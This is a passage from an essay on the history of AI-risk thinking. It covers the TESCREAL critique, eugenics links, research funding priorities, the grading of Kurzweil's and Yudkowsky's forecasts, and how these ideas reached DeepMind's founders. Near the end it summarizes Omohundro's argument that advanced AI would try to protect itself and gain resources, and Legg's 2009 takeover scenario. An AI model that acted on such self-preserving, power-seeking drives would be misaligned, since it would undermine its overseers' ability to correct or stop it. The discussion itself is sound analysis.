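In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called the TESCREAL bundle a secular religion that atheists had invented to replace the hope they had lost, with AI as its God if all went well and its demon if not. Torres put Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the same bundle because both think advanced technology could bring vast abundance and disagree only about the danger on the way. Torres argued that this vision and the profit motive together explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents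 the full argument, published in 2024, on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

The Extropians list, SL4 and LessWrong shared members, which supports the claim that these groups are connected. But accounts differ on whether effective altruism or longtermism came first. Torres wrote that longtermism emerged from effective altruism in the early 2010s. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, puts longtermism first, because Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, was working with Bostrom by 2006, several years before effective altruism had a name. Her order makes the link to transhumanism more direct.

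Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepted that people in Silicon Valley share premises they seldom state, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much American Republicans and Democrats share, such as a belief in elections. But Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these ideas as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also saw nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning by improving this world, which humanists had done openly since at least 1933.

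Torres has conceded part of this, telling Sirius that transhumanists include democratic socialists and Mormons, and that the label was meant to capture the movement's worst and most influential side. Globaia also notes, in its summary of the 2024 paper, that not everyone in these groups believes everything in the bundle. With those qualifications, the acronym helps show who influenced whom, but it is a poor guide to policy views because Yudkowsky wants to stop the work that Andreessen wants to speed up.

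The label is least apt for people with no transhumanist past. People of Color in Tech quotes a tweet in which Gebru wrote that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, became worried about AI late in his career, as did Geoffrey Hinton. If citing Bostrom is enough to make someone a member, membership can't explain why that person is worried.

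Torres (2025) also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind AI safety. But Yudkowsky has been open about his transhumanism since he was seventeen, and their argument that training can produce unintended goals would be just as strong or weak if someone with no hopes for a posthuman future had made it.

### The link to eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children or what traits children inherit. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early advocate of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists as a risk the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children and humanity would gradually become less intelligent. But Bostrom added that evolution works so slowly that other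 developments would make the issue moot long before it mattered, so the passage is weaker evidence than the quotation suggests.

Most transhumanists say that parents should make such choices, whereas the eugenicists of the early twentieth century had governments sterilize people by force. The difference is large, but the worry remains because parents choose under social pressure and expensive enhancements would go to rich families first. Torres told Sirius that changing an embryo's genes to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible, but feared that it would lead to enhancement. Carrico's question about whom an enhancement would benefit applies here too.

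This history is a good reason to look closely at any plan in which a small group decides what counts as a better kind of human, but it doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, a statistical method that medical researchers who detest his politics use every day.

### Did the later critics read the bloggers?

At least one academic critic, Syed Mustafa Ali, drew directly on Carrico. *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites Carrico for the promise of "super-intelligence and super-abundance" and for the observation that the people who hold these beliefs are mostly white, Western men. Ali criticized Geraci for writing about "our" religious concerns as though everyone shared them. He also suggested that fear of extinction may work as a strategy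 for keeping white dominance when others challenge it. The criticism of Geraci is sound, but the suggestion about white dominance is much harder to test, because people who simply believed the technical arguments would be expected to have the same fear.

Torres seems to have reached the critique by another route. Their second published paper, in the 2000s, criticized transhumanism. According to Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they then promoted longtermism for about a decade, until they publicly broke with it in December 2019. They knew the movement's literature well, and they did not mention Carrico when they told Sirius how they came to the subject. Gebru came from research on the harms of systems already in use. Torres and Gebru could both have found the religious comparison almost anywhere by then, so its reappearance is weak evidence that they took it from Carrico.

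The same is true of Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he criticized technology billionaires' plans for space colonies, immortality and superintelligence as a promise of salvation that is also profitable. Carrico had said something similar about the 1990s, describing Extropianism as the concentrated essence of the dot-com boom's "irrational exuberance". In 2007 he justified his attention to such small groups partly by the risk that powerful people would adopt a diluted version of their ideas, as some very rich people had done by the time Becker wrote about them.

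### Who sets the priorities

Many researchers who study AI's present harms now make a version of Carrico's complaint about budgets. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports their charge that a focus on extinction comes naturally to elites, who are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Torres adds a philosophical objection, that a calculation of Bostrom's could seem to justify almost any sacrifice in the present. If there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 is worth 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 expected lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

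Brennan answered that philosophers in the movement mostly regard such results as paradoxes to solve, and that the practical disagreement is about facts. People who work on AI risk generally expect the danger within decades. If they are right, it threatens people alive today, which is reason to care about it without counting 10^52 future lives. Brennan also noted that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which would be hard to enforce without the threat of force that Torres condemns in Yudkowsky's treaty.

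Whether distant risks crowd out present ones is partly an empirical question. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk did not make them less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but the critics' charge is also about money and research, which the experiments did not measure.

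In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers and overtook AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 55% of the 254 papers that focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

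Their definitions produce some of this gap. Each paper could have only one main category, and they defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would rarely count as safety, even if it was presented as safety research. The definitions did not stop a safety paper from mentioning race, so the figure of eight is more informative. The total number of papers nearly tripled, so ethics research could have grown even as safety overtook it. The growth of safety research is therefore not in itself evidence of diversion. Showing that one displaced the other would require tracking where researchers and grants went.

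Crary's criticism of the funding is more concrete. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* describes the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, advised the fund, which committed $14 million to his main organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to another group he advised. A jury later convicted the exchange's founder of fraud. A few people who knew one another were deciding, with money from a single source, which of humanity's problems came first, though none of this shows that the fund chose bad causes.

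AI companies make similar decisions when they write safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangers would make them hold back a model. Silva and Oduro, who take their history of the field from Gebru and Torres, note that most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but contain no threshold for racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. A company could reply that it can correct a biased model after release but nobody can reverse an extinction, and that discrimination law already covers the rest. That would be a sensible division of labour where regulators have the staff and access to enforce the law. Even then, the company alone decides how much danger to accept on behalf of people who never agreed to take the risk.

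## Scoring the old predictions

When Shermer joked that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be," he was appealing to a track record, using how people's past predictions turned out as evidence about their present ones. Enthusiasts do the same when they repeat that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions have come true. Graders have scored him as low as 7% and as high as 94%, so readers need to know how each grader arrived at the score.

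### How to grade a forecaster

The simplest score, the share of predictions that came true, is easy to distort. Vague wording leaves each grader to decide what the forecaster meant. In 1999 Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 computation would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. The 34 people who later graded this prediction disagreed about it more than about any other. Easy predictions also raise a score without showing skill. The same graders gave their best mark to Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue.

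Linked predictions cause a less obvious problem, because the score depends on how the grader counts them. Suppose a forecaster makes ten groups of four predictions, and in each group the last three can come true only if the first does. All four come true in five of the groups, and none do in the other five. The forecaster scores 50% (20 out of 40) if the grader counts every prediction, but 80% (20 out of 25) if the grader counts each failed group as a single mistake.

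Forecasters can also choose their examples. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists on his blog, points out that someone with a 4% success rate can make 500 predictions and then advertise the 20 that came true.

A score means little without a baseline, which is how well somebody else would have done on the same questions. If a forecaster gives probabilities, graders can use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower Brier scores are better.

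Suppose Ann makes ten safe predictions, giving each a 95% chance, and all ten come true. Her Brier score is 0.0025. Bob gives a 60% chance to each of ten events that everyone else puts at 10%, and six happen. He scores 0.24, nearly a hundred times worse than Ann. But everyone else scores 0.49 on Bob's questions, so he knew something they didn't, while Ann may have only told people what they already believed.

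Kurzweil rarely gave probabilities, so his graders had to count hits and misses.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reported that one group chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of its assessments and "false" or "weakly false" in 46%. A second group, from a website where volunteers earned points for good deeds, graded more harshly, with 30% and 57%.

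*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives more detail about the first group. Nine volunteers each received the statements in random order and graded as many as they liked. They counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying nearly a third of the 531 assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. The second group did not work in random order, so its result deserves less weight.

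Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions and counted 102 of 108 as correct, then 127 of 147 in a later review. The later review is the source of the widely cited 86% figure. It counts as correct 12 predictions that he called "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Without them, the score is 78%.

Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several reasons for the gap. Kurzweil knew what he had meant by his vague sentences and read them generously. He may have thought new products were more widespread than they were, or the volunteers may not have known about them. He also seemed to call a technology "common" once somebody could buy it. He divided the book into fewer predictions than Armstrong did, which matters if he counted a failed group of linked statements only once.

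Armstrong and his co-authors thought 42% was impressive because many of Kurzweil's predictions were specific. One was that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers as powerful as a human brain. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggested that he did not learn from his mistakes. They concluded, sensibly, that people should trust his model of steady exponential growth in computing more than his personal judgment. But nobody had measured a baseline, so calling 42% impressive was also a personal judgment. One reader remembered that as a high-school student, around 1999, he had marked in the margins of the book which predictions he agreed with. Those notes would have been a useful comparison, although it is easier to judge a prediction than to come up with one.

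The predictions for 2019 did much worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 statements in 2020, half of their 3,078 assessments were "false" and another 15% "weakly false". Only 24% were "true" or "weakly true".

Some readers suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but wrong about when. If he is always ten years early, most of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true by 2039. Either result would be interesting, but if graders keep extending the deadline, they will eventually count almost any feasible technology as a success.

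### Why Luu reached 7%

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited a Wikipedia page of Kurzweil's predictions to support the 86% figure. Luu graded that list instead, using the page as it stood at the time. Of the 59 predictions he could judge, he marked 4 correct, or 7%. Including a few borderline items raised the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

Luu read each prediction strictly as written. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Computers the size of books existed, but Luu marked the prediction wrong because Kurzweil had written "and", which required all four sizes. Luu also thought the few correct predictions were mostly dull. One was that the world economy would not collapse, and another was that deaf people would use cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999.

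Strict reading stops a forecaster from claiming credit for vaguely similar outcomes, but it can also hide a real success. Kurzweil predicted that both neural networks and genetic algorithms (which improve a program by imitating natural selection) would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong, again because of the "and". Genetic algorithms never became central to AI, but neural networks did. Few experts expected that in 1999, which makes this half of the prediction one of the most informative things in the book.

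Luu also objected to how people used the volunteers' figures. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had cited them in arguing that past futurists did well enough for long-range forecasting to be worth attempting. The 12% figure for 2019 is the share of assessments in which a volunteer marked a prediction "true", not the share of predictions that were true. When Luu averaged the marks for each statement, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

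Luu is right about the difference, but his 3% is too harsh. If 80% of graders say "true" (1 point) and 20% say "false" (5 points), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true", so a statement needs near-unanimous support to count as "true". The same method puts only 32 of the 105 statements, or 30%, firmly in the "false" group, although half of all assessments said "false". His other complaint, that volunteers skipped many statements, applies mainly to the 2009 list. For 2019 they completed 86% of the possible assessments.

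| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The volunteers' rows show shares of assessments, count weak verdicts as right or wrong, and exclude "cannot decide". Even the most generous outside graders gave Kurzweil no more than half the score he gave himself.

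Luu graded other forecasters the same way. Michio Kaku, a physicist who writes popular books about the future, got 3%. Steve Yegge, a programmer who made predictions about the software industry in 2004, got about 50%. Luu thought that Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s did better because they knew their industry in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. But this is weaker evidence than his grading of the futurists, because he chose the successful forecasters from memory and took the futurists from an independent list.

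The economist Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bets against people who have made rash claims, so his record shows that he is good at spotting them. Someone using this strategy would never predict a large change until it was nearly certain.

### Results by field

The five statements about 2019 that every volunteer marked "false" all concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional images. Kurzweil expected phone calls with images projected into the eye, convincing artificial touch, and sex with distant or simulated partners, which people would often prefer to ordinary sex.

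Kurzweil's predictions about computer hardware were mixed. He was roughly right about speed. Luu conceded that a $1,000 computer could technically perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009, but thought this was a poor measure of performance. Kurzweil was wrong about how computers would look and what they would be made of. Manufacturers still use silicon, not the carbon nanotubes he expected by 2019, and cables have not disappeared.

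His medical predictions also did badly. He was wrong to expect that robotic leg braces would let paralysed people walk by the early 2000s, and his forecast of life expectancy failed too.

Kurzweil did better on software. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that many of the 2019 predictions about speech recognition, translation and neural networks had come true only in the few years before the deadline, and doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating from the progress of existing methods. Luu accepted that people used translation software in conversation by 2019, but called the prediction almost meaningless.

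This pattern is an impression, since nobody has published a proper tally by field. A plausible reason for it is that a company can send improved software to millions of people overnight, while a medical device needs trials and a headset has to be cheap and comfortable enough for people to want it.

*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a similar distinction. After reading many old predictions, its author thought futurists had usually been much better than educated opinion at judging what would become feasible, but too optimistic about dates. They were also bad at predicting social effects and which inventions would sell. A reader gave the example of writers before the First World War, who correctly predicted large airships but wrongly expected them to capture cities and sink navies.

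Events in society can also make a prediction come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. Graders marked both predictions wrong, and a year later the pandemic made them true for a time. Video calls had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person.

### Dates for human-level AI

The Extropians' dated forecasts from the 1990s did poorly. Clemmensen predicted a singularity by 2006, and Yudkowsky predicted one in 2008. Leitl's date of 2050 is still open, and Lias, who refused to give a date, can't be scored. Moravec did better on hardware. He estimated the brain's power at about 10 trillion calculations per second, and by 2010 a $10 million supercomputer was faster than that. But human-level AI did not arrive with that hardware, so an accurate forecast of computing power was not enough to predict when it would.

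The first systematic study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), covered many more forecasters. It used 257 predictions, dating back to 1950, that the Singularity Institute had collected. Armstrong and Sotala extracted dates for human-level AI from 95 of these and tested whether two popular jokes about such dates were true.

Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they estimated, only 12 (22%) had named a date within five years of their expected death. This result also weakens the charge that the forecasts are wishful thinking.

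The other joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, fit the data better. About a third of the predictions put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern, partly because a prediction can fail only after its date has passed, so the failures were bound to include few long-range forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical dates, which suggested that expertise added nothing, but this finding was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on a stated argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasons on some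 occasions but not others.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong then compared four groups. "AGI researchers" here means people who were trying to build general AI, rather than ordinary AI researchers.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
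|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they differ a good deal. People who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or people who expected AI soon may have been more likely to choose that work.

The database also over-represents people who wanted to make a public prediction. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, which suggests that the optimists of that period were less typical than their fame implies. The database counted his whole survey as one prediction.

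Armstrong and Sotala had good theoretical reasons to distrust all these dates. Experts judge best when a task repeats and they get quick feedback, and inventing human-level AI offers neither condition. They also distinguished progress by steady work, which people can schedule, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could predict when it would come. But steady work on AI has since produced systems that supply some insights themselves, as the AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows. The two kinds of progress are therefore harder to separate than they seemed in 2012.

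The joke that AI is always 20 years away is also weaker evidence against new forecasts than people think. The same forecast can be wrong in 1965 and 1985 and right the next time. Someone who said "20 years" in 2010 was predicting AI by 2030, which looks far more reasonable now than it did when Armstrong and Sotala wrote.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's past predictions. Yudkowsky had just published "Death with Dignity", a post that treated human extinction as nearly certain, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had studied the subject for a long time.

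Two of his examples were clear failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology, the invention he then feared most, to arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also developing a programming language for this purpose, Flare, whose documentation said it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

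The other examples were more debatable. Garfinkel included Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He also thought the arguments for AI risk had large gaps in the early 2010s, when Yudkowsky put the chance of disaster at around 50%. He complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account when stating his confidence.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had formed a poor impression while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had then used the examples that came to mind first. One reader objected that the post's title suggested a balanced assessment of how much to defer to Yudkowsky, when the post listed only failures. Garfinkel used old predictions because newer ones are harder to grade. This is true, but it means that the clearest evidence comes from predictions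 Yudkowsky made when he was about 20.

The two clear failures are also related, so they count for less than two separate ones. Yudkowsky wanted to finish his AI before nanotechnology arrived, which linked the dates, and both predictions came from the same belief that a few breakthroughs would change everything within a decade. Garfinkel did not accept Yudkowsky's youth as an excuse. He argued that most people that age do not help found an organization because they expect a new technology to kill everyone, and he found the old belief strikingly similar to the present one.

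Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident but rejected the conclusion. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because people avoid large mistakes if they never make large claims. He thought the main benefit of deferring to someone is learning which ideas to take seriously, and many researchers had come to share Yudkowsky's concerns. He suggested correcting for the overconfidence but still giving Yudkowsky's view considerable weight.

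Another commenter replied that the exact probability matters to anyone with money to allocate. Suppose the probability that AI will kill everyone is p. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic then does lasting good only if AI doesn't kill everyone, so its value is multiplied by 1 − p. If p is 50%, the work keeps half its value. If p is 95%, which some readers thought was close to Yudkowsky's real estimate, it keeps 5%, and if p is 99.99%, it keeps 0.01%. A donor who accepted the highest figure would stop funding almost everything except work on AI risk.

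Garfinkel later conceded that he had not shown how to balance Yudkowsky's originality against his mistakes. He said he should have either defended his advice properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. The second is a fair description of what the post achieved. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to distrust his predicted dates and near-certain claims, but readers can't judge from it whether his arguments are correct.

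A fuller record would include a later prediction on which Yudkowsky did better than Christiano. In "IMO challenge bet with Eliezer" (2022), Christiano recorded that he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is only modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because it is one event and his probability was about twice Christiano's.

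### Scoring the doubters

Doubters are harder to grade because few of them named dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an early exception in that his prediction can be judged on its substance. He argued from the 1960s that AI researchers' methods, which relied on explicit rules and symbols, would soon stall. Armstrong and colleagues call his work very prescient and contrast it with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field. The leading scientists who wrote the proposal had studied the problem and should have been more reliable than an outsider, but they expected rapid progress and were wildly wrong. Dreyfus was right about the methods of his time, but his broader doubts about thinking machines have held up less well because neural networks can learn much of what nobody could write down as rules.

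Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, accepted a test with a deadline. In 2002 he bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The stakes were $20,000, which the winner would direct to a charity. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

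1. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, for two hours per candidate.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.
4. The computer must pass both parts.

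Two hours is long enough for a skilled judge to probe memory and consistency, and the last condition makes the test harder than it first appears. Even a computer that the judges could not distinguish from the people would finish in the top half of the four only about half the time, or slightly more often because of ties. But Kurzweil may call for tests before 2029 if he raises the money, and a single success wins the bet. A computer with a one-in-three chance of passing each test would have about a 70% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

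The bet is still open and will remain so until the deadline unless Kurzweil wins first. In the best published result so far, from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Those conversations lasted five minutes, which is too short to settle the bet. But in 2002 many people doubted that a computer could do even this by 2029, and Kurzweil's position now looks much stronger than it did then.

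Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the most careful record of his own predictions of any doubter. In "My Dated Predictions" (January 2018), he listed forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. He predicted that each event would happen by a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or not in his lifetime.

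A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks wrote that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He will be right if such a robot arrives in 2049, in 2300 or never. These entries test whether enthusiasts' dates are too early, which is what he wanted to know, but they don't penalize him for being too pessimistic about the years after the date he gave.

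His more informative forecasts give both an earliest and a latest date. He expected the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and wrote that researchers would already have published papers about it. He later counted large language models as a success. The timing was excellent, and the transformer had already appeared in a 2017 paper. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a grader as strict as Luu might mark the prediction wrong.

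Many forecasters who gave probabilities badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of AI progress. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, to be about 13% in June 2022. Steinhardt reported in "AI Forecasting: One Year In" (2022) that the actual best score was 50%.

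The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments. According to the institute's "Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament" (2025), the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

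AI researchers made similar mistakes. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024), Grace's survey of 2,778 researchers, found that respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. A survey only a year earlier had put that date at 2060. The answers also depended heavily on the question. The same researchers put the date for even odds of machines being able to do every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The errors continued into 2026, when Cotra's forecast of AI task lengths proved too low within two months.

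Kurzweil's predictions about headsets and medicine were far too early, while the professionals' predictions about mathematics and coding were too late. AI has improved fastest on work like Olympiad problems and tests, and success on them does not show that Brooks is wrong about robots. But someone who trusted cautious experts in 2022 would have been badly prepared for what AI could do in 2026.

### What a record on dates says about danger

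A warning about a future technology combines two estimates:

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(the technology arrives by T) × P(it then causes a catastrophe by T)

Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology got the date wrong. Nobody had built the machines by 2010, so nobody found out whether they would be as deadly as he feared. Likewise, his failure to build an AI by 2010 is evidence about his dates but not, by itself, about what a superintelligence would do.

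The same person makes both estimates, so someone who is too sure about dates may also be too sure about disaster. If a forecaster's 95% claims come true only half the time, a reader could treat a claimed 95% chance of extinction as 50%, or as 20% if the record were worse. Either would be an extraordinary danger. Garfinkel's own estimate was a few per cent this century, which he still considered extremely high. A poor record is a reason to lower the estimate, but readers need the arguments and other evidence to judge how far.

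Predictions of danger can also fail on the second estimate. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The population kept growing, but food production grew faster. According to Luu, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s" when the famines did not come, and later denied having made predictions. The failed prediction counts heavily against Ehrlich's judgment because the population grew as he had feared, but without the mass starvation he had called unavoidable.

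Predictions of extinction differ from the others because nobody would be left to grade one that came true. Every extinction prediction that people can grade has therefore failed, and that would be the case whether the danger was large or small.

Good forecasters cannot settle the matter either. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%. When the organizers later checked the short-term predictions, they found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. Being good at predicting next year's AI test scores may not make someone good at judging what a superintelligence would do.

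Dates still matter for deciding what to do. If AI arrives ten years earlier than a government expects, researchers have ten fewer years to make it safe. The recent mistakes of cautious forecasters are also relevant to the danger, because people had less time than they thought.

Graders can examine a claim about danger more directly by separating what could happen from what would. Armstrong and colleagues did this with a 2008 paper in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI, even one built only to play chess, would try to improve itself, protect itself and gain resources because these would help it achieve its goal. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that an AI could behave this way but found little evidence that it usually would. Many people have goals without seeking ever more power, and a slightly irrational AI may never lose enough from its irrationality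 to correct it. Omohundro's paper is therefore a serious warning but not a forecast. Researchers can test parts of it on existing systems if they say beforehand which behaviour would count against it.

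## How the arguments reached researchers and governments

Omohundro presented his ideas about self-improving AI in 2007 at the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute had founded the year before with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists two founders of DeepMind, a future founder of Anthropic, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, among the speakers from 2006 to 2012. In its introduction to a podcast about superintelligence, the Financial Times calls the Extropians "surprisingly influential".

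Researchers who spoke at the Summit met transhumanists there but did not necessarily agree with them. Brooks, Horgan and Shermer all spoke and remained skeptics. Similar ideas are even weaker evidence of influence than a shared event, because two people may have reached the same conclusion separately. Funding, citations and people's own accounts of what persuaded them are better evidence, particularly accounts written at the time.

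### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, is the clearest link between the online discussions and a leading AI company. Around 2000 he worked for Webmind, which Goertzel had co-founded. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had persuaded him in about 2001 that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. He came to expect human-level AI by about 2028, and in 2011 he still put the chance of that at 50%.

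Legg also argued with Yudkowsky's circle. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to be the first to build one. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building powerful AI sooner unless Legg knew his plan would end well. AI companies and Yudkowsky's institute still disagree about this.

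Legg set out his worry most fully on Halloween 2009, in a talk to 50 people at a London meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, summarized the argument:

1. By the early 2020s, desktop computers will perform 10^15 operations per second.
2. Researchers will have powerful algorithms that reproduce what deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, can do. They will also understand fairly well how brains learn from reward.
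3. Many groups will therefore build brain-like AI, and the most promising will get time on supercomputers that perform 10^18 operations per second.
4. Nobody will yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

The danger lies in the third step, when a program that runs on a desktop computer and is almost as capable as a person would suddenly have a thousand times as much computing power. Much of the scenario was accurate. A supercomputer officially passed 10^18 operations per second in 2022, deep networks and learning from reward became central to AI, and no accepted theory of Friendly AI exists. But brain research contributed much less than Legg assumed, and companies reached today's abilities through a series of larger and better-trained models, without the single jump he feared.

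Legg wrote in 2009 that betting on one tightly constrained design would almost certainly fail. He wanted a funder to support several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and make the leading design as safe as possible once a team began to succeed. In August 2010 he and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the Summit, and that November they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

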